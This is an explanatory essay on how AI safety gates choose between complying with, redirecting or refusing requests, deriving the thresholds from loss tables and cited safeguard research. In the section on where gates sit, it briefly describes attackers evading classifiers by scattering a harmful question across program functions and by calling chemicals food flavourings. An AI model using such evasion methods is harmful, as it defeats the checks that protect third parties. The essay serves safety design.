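# Choosing thresholds for refusing, redirecting or complying in AI safety systems

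## What a safety gate decides and what it knows

A safety gate is the part of an AI system that decides whether the system answers a request in full, redirects it or refuses it. Companies that sell access to chatbots and AI agents (models that act through software tools) usually run one, under names such as safeguard, guardrail or content filter. The gate's input is mostly the text of a conversation, which can't establish what the person will do with the answer, so the gate has to work with probabilities. Someone must therefore set one threshold of suspicion above which the system withholds part of its help, and a higher one above which it gives none.

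### One request and three responses

A request is dual-use when its answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which announces a training method, gives the example of a user who asks what battery type, wire length and electric current will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user may be preparing a firework display or building a bomb, and the wording is consistent with both.

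Complying means answering such a request in full, with the model the user asked for. OpenAI's older model o3 did this, giving a calculation and a list of components. Refusing means giving no help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, reports that o3 refused in one sentence when asked for the same information in slightly blunter words. Redirecting means doing anything in between. GPT-5 did this by withholding the figures, pointing to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offering a circuit template with no numbers.

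The two kinds of mistake harm different people. If the system complies and the user is building a bomb, the harm falls on people who had no part in the conversation. If it refuses a display technician, the technician loses the help and the company loses some goodwill. Redirecting has drawbacks in both cases, since the technician has more work to do and the bomb-builder may still learn something, but it usually does less harm than the worse of the two mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a choice. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Frustrated users complain, but victims of a harmful answer may never learn where the help came from, so a company that adjusts its gate by complaints alone will hear about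 wrongful refusals and not about harmful answers.

### Where gates sit

A gate can be trained into the model itself, or it can be a classifier, a separate automated system that scores text for potential harm. A classifier can score the request or the answer as the model writes it.

Training can teach the model itself to choose. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs to pick between a direct answer, a restricted one (a "safe completion") and a refusal that offers alternatives. But a model can recognise the right kind of response and still write an unsafe one. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. When a model answered a dual-use prompt unsafely, they showed it the prompt again and asked which kind of response was appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed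 the risk. Others, including GPT-5.4, more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, even though they hadn't given one the first time. A separate classifier is useful here because it can stop an answer that the model has already begun to write.

A classifier on the request runs before the model writes anything, and it may read more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models also cover files, memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Harm does not always show in the request, though. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it.

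A classifier that reads the answer can catch some of what the request conceals. *Exstill* (2026) describes one at Anthropic that scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and halts the model once the score crosses a threshold. Attackers got around this as well, by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. In adversarial testing it roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though the counts were small, with 13 under the old system and 2 under the new one. Agents can be checked at further points, and Microsoft lists the call that an agent proposes to send to a tool and the content that the tool returns.

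The actions available to a safety gate depend on when it acts. Before the first word of an answer appears, it can still refuse, redirect or comply. If it stops the answer after the user has read half of it, the user is left with a partial answer that nobody designed.

### Four forms of redirection

Redirecting a request means answering part of it, asking a clarifying question, passing it to a weaker model or sending it for human review. These options have little in common except that each falls between full help and none.

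A partial answer gives the user some of the specific content and withholds the rest. The grading scale in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) separates "partial" from "alternative", a substitute that the assistant chose, and from "none", which includes a lecture or a list of helplines. Partial answers and alternatives both count as redirection, but one may be much less safe than the other. On dual-use prompts, Uppaal and colleagues found that an automated grader judged 58% of high-level answers on the original topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first recast the request as a safer task. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models chose the form of answer themselves and may have given more high-level answers to riskier prompts. Still, vagueness alone seems to offer poor protection. The "partial" label is even broader in biology, where *RefusalBench*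 (2026) found partial responses ranging from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer to harmless related information.

A clarifying question gives the gate new information, and the gate then decides again. This works well for ambiguous requests but less well against malicious users, who can lie in their answers. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

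Fallback means passing the request to a weaker model, as happens with flagged biology questions on Claude Fable models. Nobody has to decide which sentences to withhold, but fallback protects only to the extent that the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability.

Human review hands the decision to a person, whose attention is limited. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) studied gates that ask an agent's user to confirm an action, and warn that routine interruptions train people to approve the most consequential alerts without careful review. A paid reviewer with a long queue probably has the same problem.

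### The probability of harm

The gate's information about whether a request is harmful reduces to one number, the probability of harm p, which is the chance that the request belongs to the harmful class given the input available to the gate. If p is 0.1 for the fireworks question, one in ten such requests in the same context comes from someone with a harmful purpose. Because p depends on context, the same words from a verified pyrotechnician would have a lower p.

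The base rate, which is the share of harmful requests in all the traffic the gate sees, has a large effect on p. Suppose that 100,000 requests arrive in a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90 of those 100 along with 1% of the benign requests, and that the gate redirects or refuses everything flagged. The 10 harmful requests that get a full answer are false negatives. The 999 benign requests that do not get one are false positives. Of the 1,089 flagged requests only 90 are harmful, so a flagged request has a p of about 0.08 and is most likely innocent, even though the classifier is a decent one. (Real gates can be much more sparing. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic.)

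Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the requests given p = 0.1 is harmful. A classifier that scored each of those 1,089 flagged requests at 0.9 might rank requests very well and still be badly calibrated. Anyone who read its scores as probabilities would refuse far too many requests.

Published error figures need careful reading because companies do not all define errors the same way. Anthropic describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use virology. Under a strict reading, sending a vaccine researcher's question to a weaker model is therefore not an error. Under the definition used here, it is a false positive because the request is benign.

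### Likelihood, severity and confidence

The likelihood of harm, its severity and the classifier's certainty are separate quantities, but people usually don't distinguish them when they call a request "risky". Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the adjustable filters on its Gemini models, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter may give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader may well find the second more severe. The Gemini filters block on probability alone. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for its cloud customers, score both probability and severity, and one sample blocked response has a probability of 0.95 but a severity of only 0.43. Microsoft grades content by severity as safe, low, medium or high. A "medium" setting therefore refers to probability in the Gemini filters and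 to severity in Microsoft's.

Confidence is harder to define, and the word is sometimes used for the probability itself, as in Google's "confidence score". An estimate of p = 0.3 may rest on thousands of similar requests with known outcomes or on almost nothing. If the gate must act at once, the difference does not matter, because the expected loss from each action depends only on p and the losses assigned to each outcome. It matters when the gate can examine the request further before acting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first uses a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and needs very little compute. The system accepts the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between, about 8%, to a full language model. The combination had a lower error rate than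 either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. This second check happens inside the gate and the user need never notice it, so it is not yet a redirection.

A single reading of a borderline request can be unreliable. When Uppaal and colleagues gave models each dual-use prompt in five wordings, the answers were safe for all five in 53% of cases and unsafe for all five in 21%. In the remaining 25% or so, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording.

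### Why the costs must enter

A loss table accounts for severity by assigning a loss to each action when the request is benign and when it is harmful. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) provides one for robots that take spoken-style instructions through a language model and can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The table below includes only the losses for clear and unsafe instructions, which here stand for benign and harmful requests, and adds the average loss at three values of p.

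| Action | Benign | Harmful | p = 0.02 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply (execute) | 0 | 20 | 0.40 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| Redirect (ask) | 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 | 3.92 | 2.80 | 1.20 |

The losses express the operator's preferences, not measurements. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because a person who insists may still get the robot to carry it out. Derner keeps these values separate from the probabilities, so an operator can change the losses without retraining anything.

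Complying has the lowest expected loss at p = 0.02, asking at 0.3, and refusing at 0.7. A single threshold can separate only two actions, so choosing among three takes a lower and an upper threshold, which can be calculated from the losses with simple algebra. At p = 0.3, a gate that could only comply or refuse would do best to refuse, but its expected loss would be more than twice that of asking. Chen and colleagues make a related complaint about guards with a single "unsafe" label, which can respond to writing to a scratch file in the same way as to deleting a home directory. But offering a third option is not enough. Small general-purpose models that they tested with all three options let more than 56% of the steps that called for a question run without one.

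Minimising the number of errors can lead to the wrong choice for a similar reason. At p = 0.3, complying is a mistake three times in ten and refusing is a mistake seven times in ten, so a gate that minimises errors complies, even though complying has the highest expected loss of the three actions in the table. With a base rate of 0.1%, a gate that answered everything would be right 99.9% of the time. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the general result that, for a choice between two verdicts, the best cut-off depends on the ratio of the two losses. More complex summary scores have the same problem. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines gates that decide alone when confident and otherwise escalate to a person. Tuning such a gate on F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, weighs the two kinds of error almost equally and leads the gate to accept nearly everything.

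Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives when choosing their thresholds for detecting cyber-attack requests. This can make sense even if a single false negative is worse than a single false positive, because they weighted error rates, not single mistakes as a loss table does. In the traffic of 100,000 requests above, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point holds up 999 more benign requests, while raising the false negative rate by one point means one more harmful request is answered. Using the losses in the table, the first change adds 999 units of loss and the second adds at most 20. The second would add more only if one harmful answer were roughly a thousand times as bad as one needless redirection. A belief of that sort about biological weapons would explain why Anthropic was willing to launch a model with almost all of biology blocked.

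## Deriving the two thresholds from a table of losses

Complying and redirecting have the same expected loss at the lower threshold, and redirecting and refusing have the same expected loss at the upper threshold. Each threshold is therefore the solution to a linear equation in p whose coefficients come from the loss table.

### The two equations

Let c0, d0 and r0 be the losses from complying with, redirecting and refusing a benign request, and let c1, d1 and r1 be the losses from doing the same to a harmful one. (Where an operator gets six such numbers is a separate problem.) A request with probability of harm p is benign with probability 1 − p, so the expected losses are:

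- comply: (1 − p) c0 + p c1
- redirect: (1 − p) d0 + p d1
- refuse: (1 − p) r0 + p r1

Complying is better than redirecting when the first line is smaller than the second. Collecting the harmful terms on the left and the benign terms on the right turns this into

p (c1 − d1) < (1 − p)(d0 − c0)

The left side is the expected harm that redirecting would prevent, and the right side is the expected nuisance it would cause. Solving for p gives

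lower threshold = (d0 − c0) / ((d0 − c0) + (c1 − d1))

The comparison between redirecting and refusing goes the same way. Redirecting is better when p (d1 − r1) < (1 − p)(r0 − d0), which gives

upper threshold = (r0 − d0) / ((r0 − d0) + (d1 − r1))

Both formulas use only differences between losses for the same kind of request. If a determined chemist would find a recipe in a library anyway, the resulting harm adds the same amount to c1, d1 and r1, so it drops out of both thresholds. It causes an error only if the operator counts it in c1 but leaves it out of r1. The unit doesn't matter either, since multiplying all six losses by the same number changes neither threshold.

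### When redirecting is worth having

The formulas assume that, on a benign request, complying causes no more loss than redirecting, and redirecting causes less loss than refusing (c0 ≤ d0 < r0). On a harmful request, the order reverses (r1 ≤ d1 < c1). If redirecting a benign request causes the same loss as complying (c0 = d0), the lower threshold is 0, and the gate should redirect whenever there is any chance that the request is harmful. If redirecting a harmful request causes the same loss as refusing it (d1 = r1), the upper threshold is 1, and refusing never has a lower expected loss than redirecting.

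A sensible order does not guarantee a middle band, because the lower threshold can still come out above the upper one. The easiest way to compare them is as odds, p/(1 − p). The lower threshold then becomes (d0 − c0)/(c1 − d1) and the upper one (r0 − d0)/(d1 − r1). The first is smaller than the second, and a middle band exists, when

(d0 − c0)(d1 − r1) < (r0 − d0)(c1 − d1)

Some rearranging puts the same condition in a form that is easier to interpret:

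(d0 − c0)/(r0 − c0) + (d1 − r1)/(c1 − r1) < 1

The first fraction is the loss from redirecting a benign user divided by the loss from wrongly refusing them. The second is the loss from redirecting a harmful request divided by the loss from answering it. Redirecting is worth having only if the two fractions add up to less than one. With the robot losses from Derner, the fractions are 0.25 and 0.1, which add up to 0.35, so the condition holds, and the thresholds are 1/19 and 0.6.

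The limit is one because a gate could always comply with some requests and refuse the rest at random. If it complied with three quarters of them, it would impose a quarter of the loss from refusing and let through three quarters of the damage, and those shares add up to one. Redirecting must do better than this random mix. Vague answers may well fail this test, because Uppaal and colleagues found high-level answers on the original topic unsafe about as often as direct ones, which would put the share of damage let through near one by itself.

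A gate that can only comply or refuse has a single threshold, where those two actions tie:

two-action threshold = (r0 − c0) / ((r0 − c0) + (c1 − r1))

When a middle band exists, this threshold always lies inside it. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, prove this using the fact that adding the numerators and the denominators of two unequal positive fractions gives a fraction between them. Adding the odds at the two edges of the band in this way, (d0 − c0)/(c1 − d1) and (r0 − d0)/(d1 − r1), gives the two-action odds, (r0 − c0)/(c1 − r1). Adding redirection to a two-action gate therefore redirects some requests that would have received a full answer and some that would have been refused.

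### A worked example

Suppose that redirecting a benign request has a loss of 1, refusing it has a loss of 4, and answering a harmful request in full has a loss of 100. Redirecting a harmful request has a loss of 5, because the user still gets some help. The table gives these losses and the expected loss of each action at three values of p.

| Action | Benign | Harmful | p = 0.005 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.5 |
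|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 50.00 |
| Redirect | 1 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 3.00 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 | 3.98 | 3.92 | 2.00 |

The lower threshold is 1/(1 + 95), which is 1/96 or about 0.010. The upper threshold is 3/(3 + 5), or 0.375. So complying is best at 0.005, redirecting at 0.02 and refusing at 0.5. The two-action threshold is 4/(4 + 100), which is 1/26 or about 0.038.

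At p = 0.02, a two-action gate would comply, which has nearly twice the expected loss of redirecting. At p = 0.1, it would refuse, with an expected loss of 3.6 compared with 1.4 for redirecting. Redirecting reduces expected loss most at the two-action threshold, where complying and refusing both have a loss of about 3.85, compared with about 1.15 for redirecting.

The base rate sets the odds of harm before any evidence. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, expresses the whole rule as a comparison of the odds of the two classes with two fixed ratios of loss differences. At the base rate of 0.1% used earlier, the initial odds of harm are 1 to 999. The lower threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 95 and the upper to odds of 3 to 5. Evidence must therefore multiply the initial odds by about 10 to justify redirecting a request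 and by about 600 to justify refusing it.

The classifier in the earlier example is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a benign one, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 90. That is enough to justify redirecting, but it falls far short of justifying a refusal. If a second classifier with the same error rates also flagged the request, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the two flags together would multiply the odds by 8,100, which is enough to justify refusing. But classifiers with similar training usually make similar mistakes, so two flags rarely raise the odds that much.

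### Changing one loss at a time

The next table shows how the thresholds respond when some losses change and the rest stay as they were.

| Change | Lower threshold | Two-action threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0104 | 0.0385 | 0.375 |
| c1 = 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.375 |
| r0 = 10 | 0.0104 | 0.0909 | 0.643 |
| d0 = 2 | 0.0206 | 0.0385 | 0.286 |
| d1 = 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0385 | 0.130 |
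| d1 = 75 | 0.0385 | 0.0385 | 0.0385 |
| c1 = 1,000 and d1 = 50 | 0.0011 | 0.0040 | 0.057 |

Raising c1 to 1,000 moves the lower threshold from 1/96 to 1/996. The upper threshold does not change, because c1 is not in its formula. An operator who becomes ten times as worried about harmful answers should therefore redirect more requests but not refuse more. If the only actions were complying and refusing, the same operator would have to refuse more, because the single threshold falls from 1/26 to 1/251. Anthropic's practice of passing flagged biology questions to a weaker model is at least consistent with the three-action result.

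The result holds only if d1 stays at 5. If a redirected answer always lets through 5% of the damage, then d1 rises to 50 when c1 rises to 1,000, and the upper threshold falls from 0.375 to about 0.057. For catastrophic subjects, how much a gate must refuse therefore depends heavily on how much of the damage its redirected answers let through.

Unlike raising c1, raising r0 leaves the lower threshold where it is and raises the upper one, so some requests are redirected instead of refused. An operator who becomes more concerned about frustrating users therefore has reason to answer more requests in full only if redirection also frustrates them, so that d0 rises too.

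Raising either redirection loss, d0 or d1, moves both thresholds and narrows the middle band, though d1 mostly moves the upper threshold. At d1 = 75, all three thresholds equal 1/26. At that value and above, redirecting is never strictly the best action, so the two-action rule applies.

When d1 is above 75, the two formulas give a lower threshold that is larger than the upper one, and a program that uses them without checking their order will make mistakes. With d1 = 80, the lower threshold is about 0.048 and the upper one about 0.036. A program that first tests whether p is below the lower threshold will comply at p = 0.04, where the expected loss is 4.00 for complying and 3.84 for refusing. A program can avoid this error by computing all three expected losses and choosing the action with the smallest.

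The table contains six losses but yields only two thresholds, so different tables can produce the same gate. In the example, setting r0 to 10, d1 to 15 and c1 to 110 gives 1/96 and 0.375 again, even though the operator now considers a wrongful refusal two and a half times as bad. An outsider who learns both of a company's thresholds therefore can't work out how bad the company thinks a wrongful refusal is. Hu proves that the losses supply at most two independent parameters to such a rule, and recommends that analysts work with the thresholds directly. This is good advice for describing a gate, but the losses are a better starting point for setting one, because they determine which threshold should move when circumstances change.

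### From Chow's reject option to three-way decisions

*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) traces the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, and lists names that different fields have since given it, including "selective classification" and "classification with abstention". In this literature, to "reject" an item means to decline to classify it, so Chow's reject option corresponds to redirecting a request, not refusing it.

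Chow's version sets the loss at 0 for a correct decision, 1 for any error and t for any rejection, so t is the only number to choose. The formulas above then give t as the lower threshold and 1 − t as the upper one. If t is 0.1, a gate would comply below 0.1, refuse above 0.9 and pass along everything in between. Once t reaches 0.5, the middle band disappears because the expected loss from guessing is no higher than the loss from passing the item along.

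Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates. When t rises slightly, the items that leave the middle band have a chance of error almost exactly equal to t. Counting these items at each value of t therefore gives the expected number of errors without checking any answers. This would be very useful to operators of safety gates, who rarely learn what a user did with an answer, but it works only if the probabilities are right.

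Treating all errors alike suits a machine that reads printed letters better than it suits a safety gate. Hu describes how later researchers relaxed this assumption in stages. Some assigned different losses to the two kinds of error but the same loss to every rejection, and others let the loss vary between rejections too. Hu's own version has six losses and yields the two thresholds derived above.

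A second derivation of the same formulas began in rough set theory, a branch of data analysis that Zdzisław Pawlak founded in the early 1980s. The theory groups items that share the same description, as a gate might group requests it cannot distinguish. A group goes into the positive region if all its items belong to the set of interest, the negative region if none do, and the boundary region if only some do. A gate that followed this rule would comply only when every request in a group was benign and refuse only when every one was harmful, so it would redirect nearly everything.

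In 1990 the computer scientist Yiyu Yao and two co-authors introduced decision-theoretic rough sets, which replace the all-or-nothing test with two probability thresholds computed from losses. Yao (2007) works out which conditions on the losses reproduce other rough set models. Pawlak's original model, for instance, results when redirecting causes no more loss than complying on a benign item and no more than refusing on a harmful one.

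The name "three-way decisions" came later, in papers from 2009 to 2011. Yao (2011) interprets the three regions as acceptance, rejection and deferment, and derives the thresholds between them from the losses. According to Yao's web page *A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, the idea began as an explanation of the three regions and grew into a general method of dividing a whole into three parts and treating each part differently. A safety gate requires only the earlier, narrower theory.

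Yao's notation uses the probability that an item belongs to the set to be accepted, which reverses the convention used so far. For a gate, that set is the benign requests and accepting means complying, so the relevant probability is 1 − p. Each loss has two subscripts, the first for the action (P for accept, B for defer, N for reject) and the second for the truth (P if the item is in the set, N if it is not).

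| Yao's symbol | Meaning for a gate | Equivalent | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| λPP | comply with a benign request | c0 | 0 |
| λBP | redirect a benign request | d0 | 1 |
| λNP | refuse a benign request | r0 | 4 |
| λPN | comply with a harmful request | c1 | 100 |
| λBN | redirect a harmful request | d1 | 5 |
| λNN | refuse a harmful request | r1 | 0 |
| α | comply if the probability of a benign request is at least this | 1 − lower threshold | 95/96 |
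| β | refuse if the probability of a benign request is at most this | 1 − upper threshold | 0.625 |

Because of the reversal, Yao's higher number, α, corresponds to the lower threshold. In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao describes α and β as tolerances for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. In the example, the gate gives a full answer only if the request is at least 99% likely to be benign, so it tolerates up to about a 1% chance that a full answer goes to someone with a harmful purpose.

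Liu and colleagues applied the rule to oil exploration, where a company can invest in a field, investigate it further or leave it alone. They assigned revenues and costs to eight types of field and computed α and β for each. Under the rule, a company facing a 40% chance of oil should invest in one type of field, because its α is 0.385. At the same probability, it should investigate another type further, because the thresholds are 0.304 and 0.419, and leave a third alone, because its β is 0.462. The thresholds for safety gates also depend on the losses in each domain, so an operator who uses one pair for fraud, malware and biology implicitly assumes that mistakes in all three cause the same relative losses.

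### Whether three actions cost less than two

If the losses and the probabilities are right, adding a third action cannot raise the expected loss, because the gate can always leave it unused. The reduction may be large. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 1,089 requests, 90 of them harmful. With the example's losses, a two-action gate refuses them all, losing 4 on each of the 999 benign requests, or 3,996 in total. A three-action gate redirects them all, losing 999 on the benign requests and 450 on the harmful ones, or 1,449 in total. Both gates also lose 1,000 on the ten harmful requests that the classifier missed, so the third action cuts the total loss by about half, from 4,996 to 2,449.

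Those ten misses now account for about 40% of the remaining loss, and the third action does not reduce it. The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates. If redirecting a harmful request really causes a loss of 80 but the operator has entered 5, the gate will still redirect the flagged requests, for a true loss of 8,199, about twice the loss from refusing them.

Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, also considers the resources used to reach a decision, and compares two procedures. The first gathers all the available information about every item, then accepts or rejects it. The second starts with a coarse description that takes little effort to obtain, settles the clear cases, and passes only the deferred ones to a stage that uses more detail and more resources. The last stage must accept or reject every remaining item. The total combines the losses from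 wrong decisions with the resources used, so the second procedure can have a lower total even if its final decisions are no better.

If a simple check uses 1 unit of resources per request and a thorough one uses 20, checking 1,000 requests thoroughly uses 20,000 units. Running the simple check on all of them and the thorough one on the 10% that remain unclear uses 1,000 plus 2,000, or 3,000 units. The two-stage sequence uses more than thorough checking alone only when more than 95% of requests go on to the second stage. Yao states the general condition: three-way decisions save most when the final stage is resource-intensive and the early stages settle most items, and they are inferior when most items reach the final stage. The Gemini system of Kramár and colleagues is well within the favourable range because its lightweight probe settles most cases.

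Yao adds that the early stages should typically use a larger α and a smaller β than the later ones. This widens the middle band at the start, so the low-compute check decides only the clearest cases.

A human reviewer at the final stage must either comply or refuse, so they may seem stricter than the gate even though both apply the same losses. With the losses in the example, the gate should redirect a request with a p of 0.1. If the reviewer studies the request and still puts p at 0.1, they should refuse it, because 0.1 is above the two-action threshold of 1/26.

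Deferral in Yao's sense is worthwhile only when it brings new information. If a gate asks a user about the purpose of a request, and honest and malicious users give the same answer, p does not change. The gate still has to choose between complying and refusing, so the question only adds to the expected loss, whatever the value of p. Redirecting to a weaker model or giving a partial answer settles the request without yielding information about the user, so it can reduce expected loss only by changing what the user receives. The threshold formulas cover both kinds of redirection, but Yao's argument about sequences supports only clarifying questions, human review and further automated checks.

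### The objection that this is only Bayesian decision theory

Under Bayesian decision theory, a decision-maker should choose the action with the smallest expected loss. Everything above applies that rule to two states and three actions, so a statistician could fairly ask what the theory of three-way decisions adds.

The derivation adds very little new mathematics. Yao bases the thresholds on what the 2011 paper calls the "well established Bayesian decision procedure", and Derner describes the rule behind the robot gate as "classical". The middle-band condition can also be derived without rough sets, as Hu did in 2011 by extending Chow's work. Hu believed that nobody had published it in general form, but Liu and colleagues had published an equivalent condition a few months earlier.

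The rule is old, but it may still be worth stating because few people follow it. Derner compares 11 earlier gates, most of them for robots or software agents. Seven don't derive their cut-offs from the losses that errors cause, and four do so only in part. Stating the losses in a model's instructions is not a reliable substitute for deriving the thresholds from them. Derner cites one study in which stated penalties barely changed a language model's willingness to abstain, and another in which they moved it in the right direction but much too little. In a third study, stating the ratio of losses helped mainly with models that reason before answering. These results favour computing the thresholds outside the model, which takes a few lines of code.

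A more serious criticism is that the theory leaves open where the probabilities come from, as Derner notes, while low thresholds require them to be very accurate. With c1 at 1,000, the gate has to distinguish a request with p = 0.0005 from one with p = 0.002. Few classifiers have been trained on enough confirmed cases of misuse to do that.

Some requests also don't fit the calculation. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* separates ambiguity, where an item might belong to either of two classes, from novelty, where it does not clearly belong to any known class. The two thresholds handle ambiguity but not novelty. A request in an invented code may receive a low p only because the classifier's training data contained nothing like it, and under the rule the system will then comply. A gate needs a separate check for such inputs.

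Hu objects that the losses are subjective, and that while the losses from errors may be known from the application, the losses from rejecting an item generally are not. Hu instead proposes a classifier that needs no losses, because it chooses the cut-offs that make its decisions as informative as possible about the true classes. That may be reasonable when nobody can say how bad an error is, but it suits a safety gate badly, because the statistics of the scores don't reflect how severe the harm is. If questions about spam and questions about nerve agents happened to produce the same distribution of scores, they would get the same cut-offs. An operator who thinks the cut-offs should differ already has some view of the losses. Hu is right, however, that the losses from rejection are the hardest to pin down. These are d0 and d1 in the notation used here, and both thresholds depend on both of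 them.

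## Estimating the losses, including those of each kind of redirection

The unit of loss is arbitrary, so an operator can set r0, the loss from wrongly refusing one benign request, to 1. The operator can also assign a loss of 0 to both answering a benign request and refusing a harmful one. The operator then needs to estimate c1, the loss from answering a harmful request in full, and the redirection losses d0 and d1, which differ for a partial answer, a clarifying question, a weaker model and human review.

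### The loss from a harmful answer

Medical researchers have a simple way of eliciting such a ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of the ten are unnecessary, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and should do a biopsy when the risk of such a cancer is above 10%. The operator of a safety gate can similarly decide how many benign requests they would refuse to prevent one harmful answer. If the limit is 99, then c1 is 99, and a gate that can only comply or refuse should refuse when p is above 0.01.

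Operators can also check an existing gate by calculating the relative losses its threshold implies. A two-action gate that starts refusing at a threshold t implies a c1 of (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 0.01 therefore implies that a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a threshold of 0.001 implies that it is 999 times as bad. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* interprets a 20% threshold for biopsy the same way, as implying that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure. An operator who left the refusal threshold at 0.5 because that was the software's default has, perhaps without noticing, treated a harmful answer as no worse than a wrongful refusal.

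If the gate can also redirect, and starts doing so at 0.01, this implies only that c1 − d1, the extra loss from fully answering a harmful request instead of redirecting it, is 99 times d0, the loss from redirecting a benign one. If redirecting a benign request is a quarter as bad as refusing it, that extra loss equals about 25 wrongful refusals, not 99.

Few people can state such a ratio when asked. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from risks so low or so high that the choice is obvious and moving inwards until the doctor is no longer sure. An operator could show a panel a set of real requests and say that one sender in 10,000 means harm, then one in 1,000, then one in 100. The rates at which panel members hesitate or disagree give a range for the threshold, which reflects their uncertainty better than a single number would.

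Liu and colleagues, who call estimating the losses a main difficulty of the three-way method, split each entry for their oil company into a revenue and a cost so that a manager can interpret it. For a harmful answer, a split into three factors is more useful:

c1 = severity × chance of harm × added share

Severity is the loss if the harm happens, measured in wrongful refusals. The chance of harm is the probability that a harmful user who gets a full answer causes the harm. The added share is the fraction of that probability that a refusal would remove, and OpenAI's test of "meaningful facilitation" concerns much the same thing. The invented figures below show why it matters to estimate the three separately.

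| Request | Severity | Chance of harm | Added share | c1 | Two-action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording for a scam email | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.091 |
| Part of a malicious program | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| A step in making a pathogen | 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |

The severities differ by a factor of 100,000, but the values of c1 differ only by a factor of 100, because most people who want to cause a pandemic would fail even with a good answer. An operator who uses the severity of the worst outcome as c1 will set the thresholds far too low.

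Vickers and colleagues make a similar point about the added share. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally bad side effect. It is worth taking only if the patient's risk is at least 10%. If the drug instead reduces the risk by a fifth, the minimum falls to 5%. Similarly, the less harm a refusal prevents, the higher p must be to justify it.

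Errors in the three factors multiply. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, c1 could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The factors can also differ within one subject, and Anthropic's four categories of cyber use suggest that some subjects need several tables.

### What refusals cost users

User studies can show how a redirected answer compares with a refusal, which is what an operator needs for d0, although they can't show how a wrongful refusal compares with a successful attack. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants in the US to imagine asking a series of questions, each with a benign or a malicious motive. For example, one participant might ask how to start a fire without matches as a camper, and another as someone who wants to destroy evidence. Each participant rated eight prepared responses on seven-point scales,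 which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how far the average rating fell below that of a full answer.

| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Fall relative to flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 3.45 | 3.68 | 2.98 | 1 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.68 | 3.08 | 2.19 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Refusal with safer, related information | 2.74 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 0.76 to 0.79 |
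| Partial answer | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.39 to 0.41 |

These averages cover both motives. For benign motives alone, the regression coefficients imply that satisfaction fell by 3.94 points after a flat refusal and by 1.56 after a partial answer, so the ratio is still 0.40. That suggests a d0 of about 0.4 for a partial answer and a little under 0.8 for safer, related information. Explaining a refusal is not redirecting, because the user still gets no help, but it seems to reduce the loss by about a fifth.

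The figure of 0.4 is probably too low for real use. The partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. Participants rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals with a stated reason. Someone only imagining a camping trip never discovers the gap, so the figure doesn't reflect the loss to a technician who relies on an incomplete answer and may discover the gap halfway through a job.

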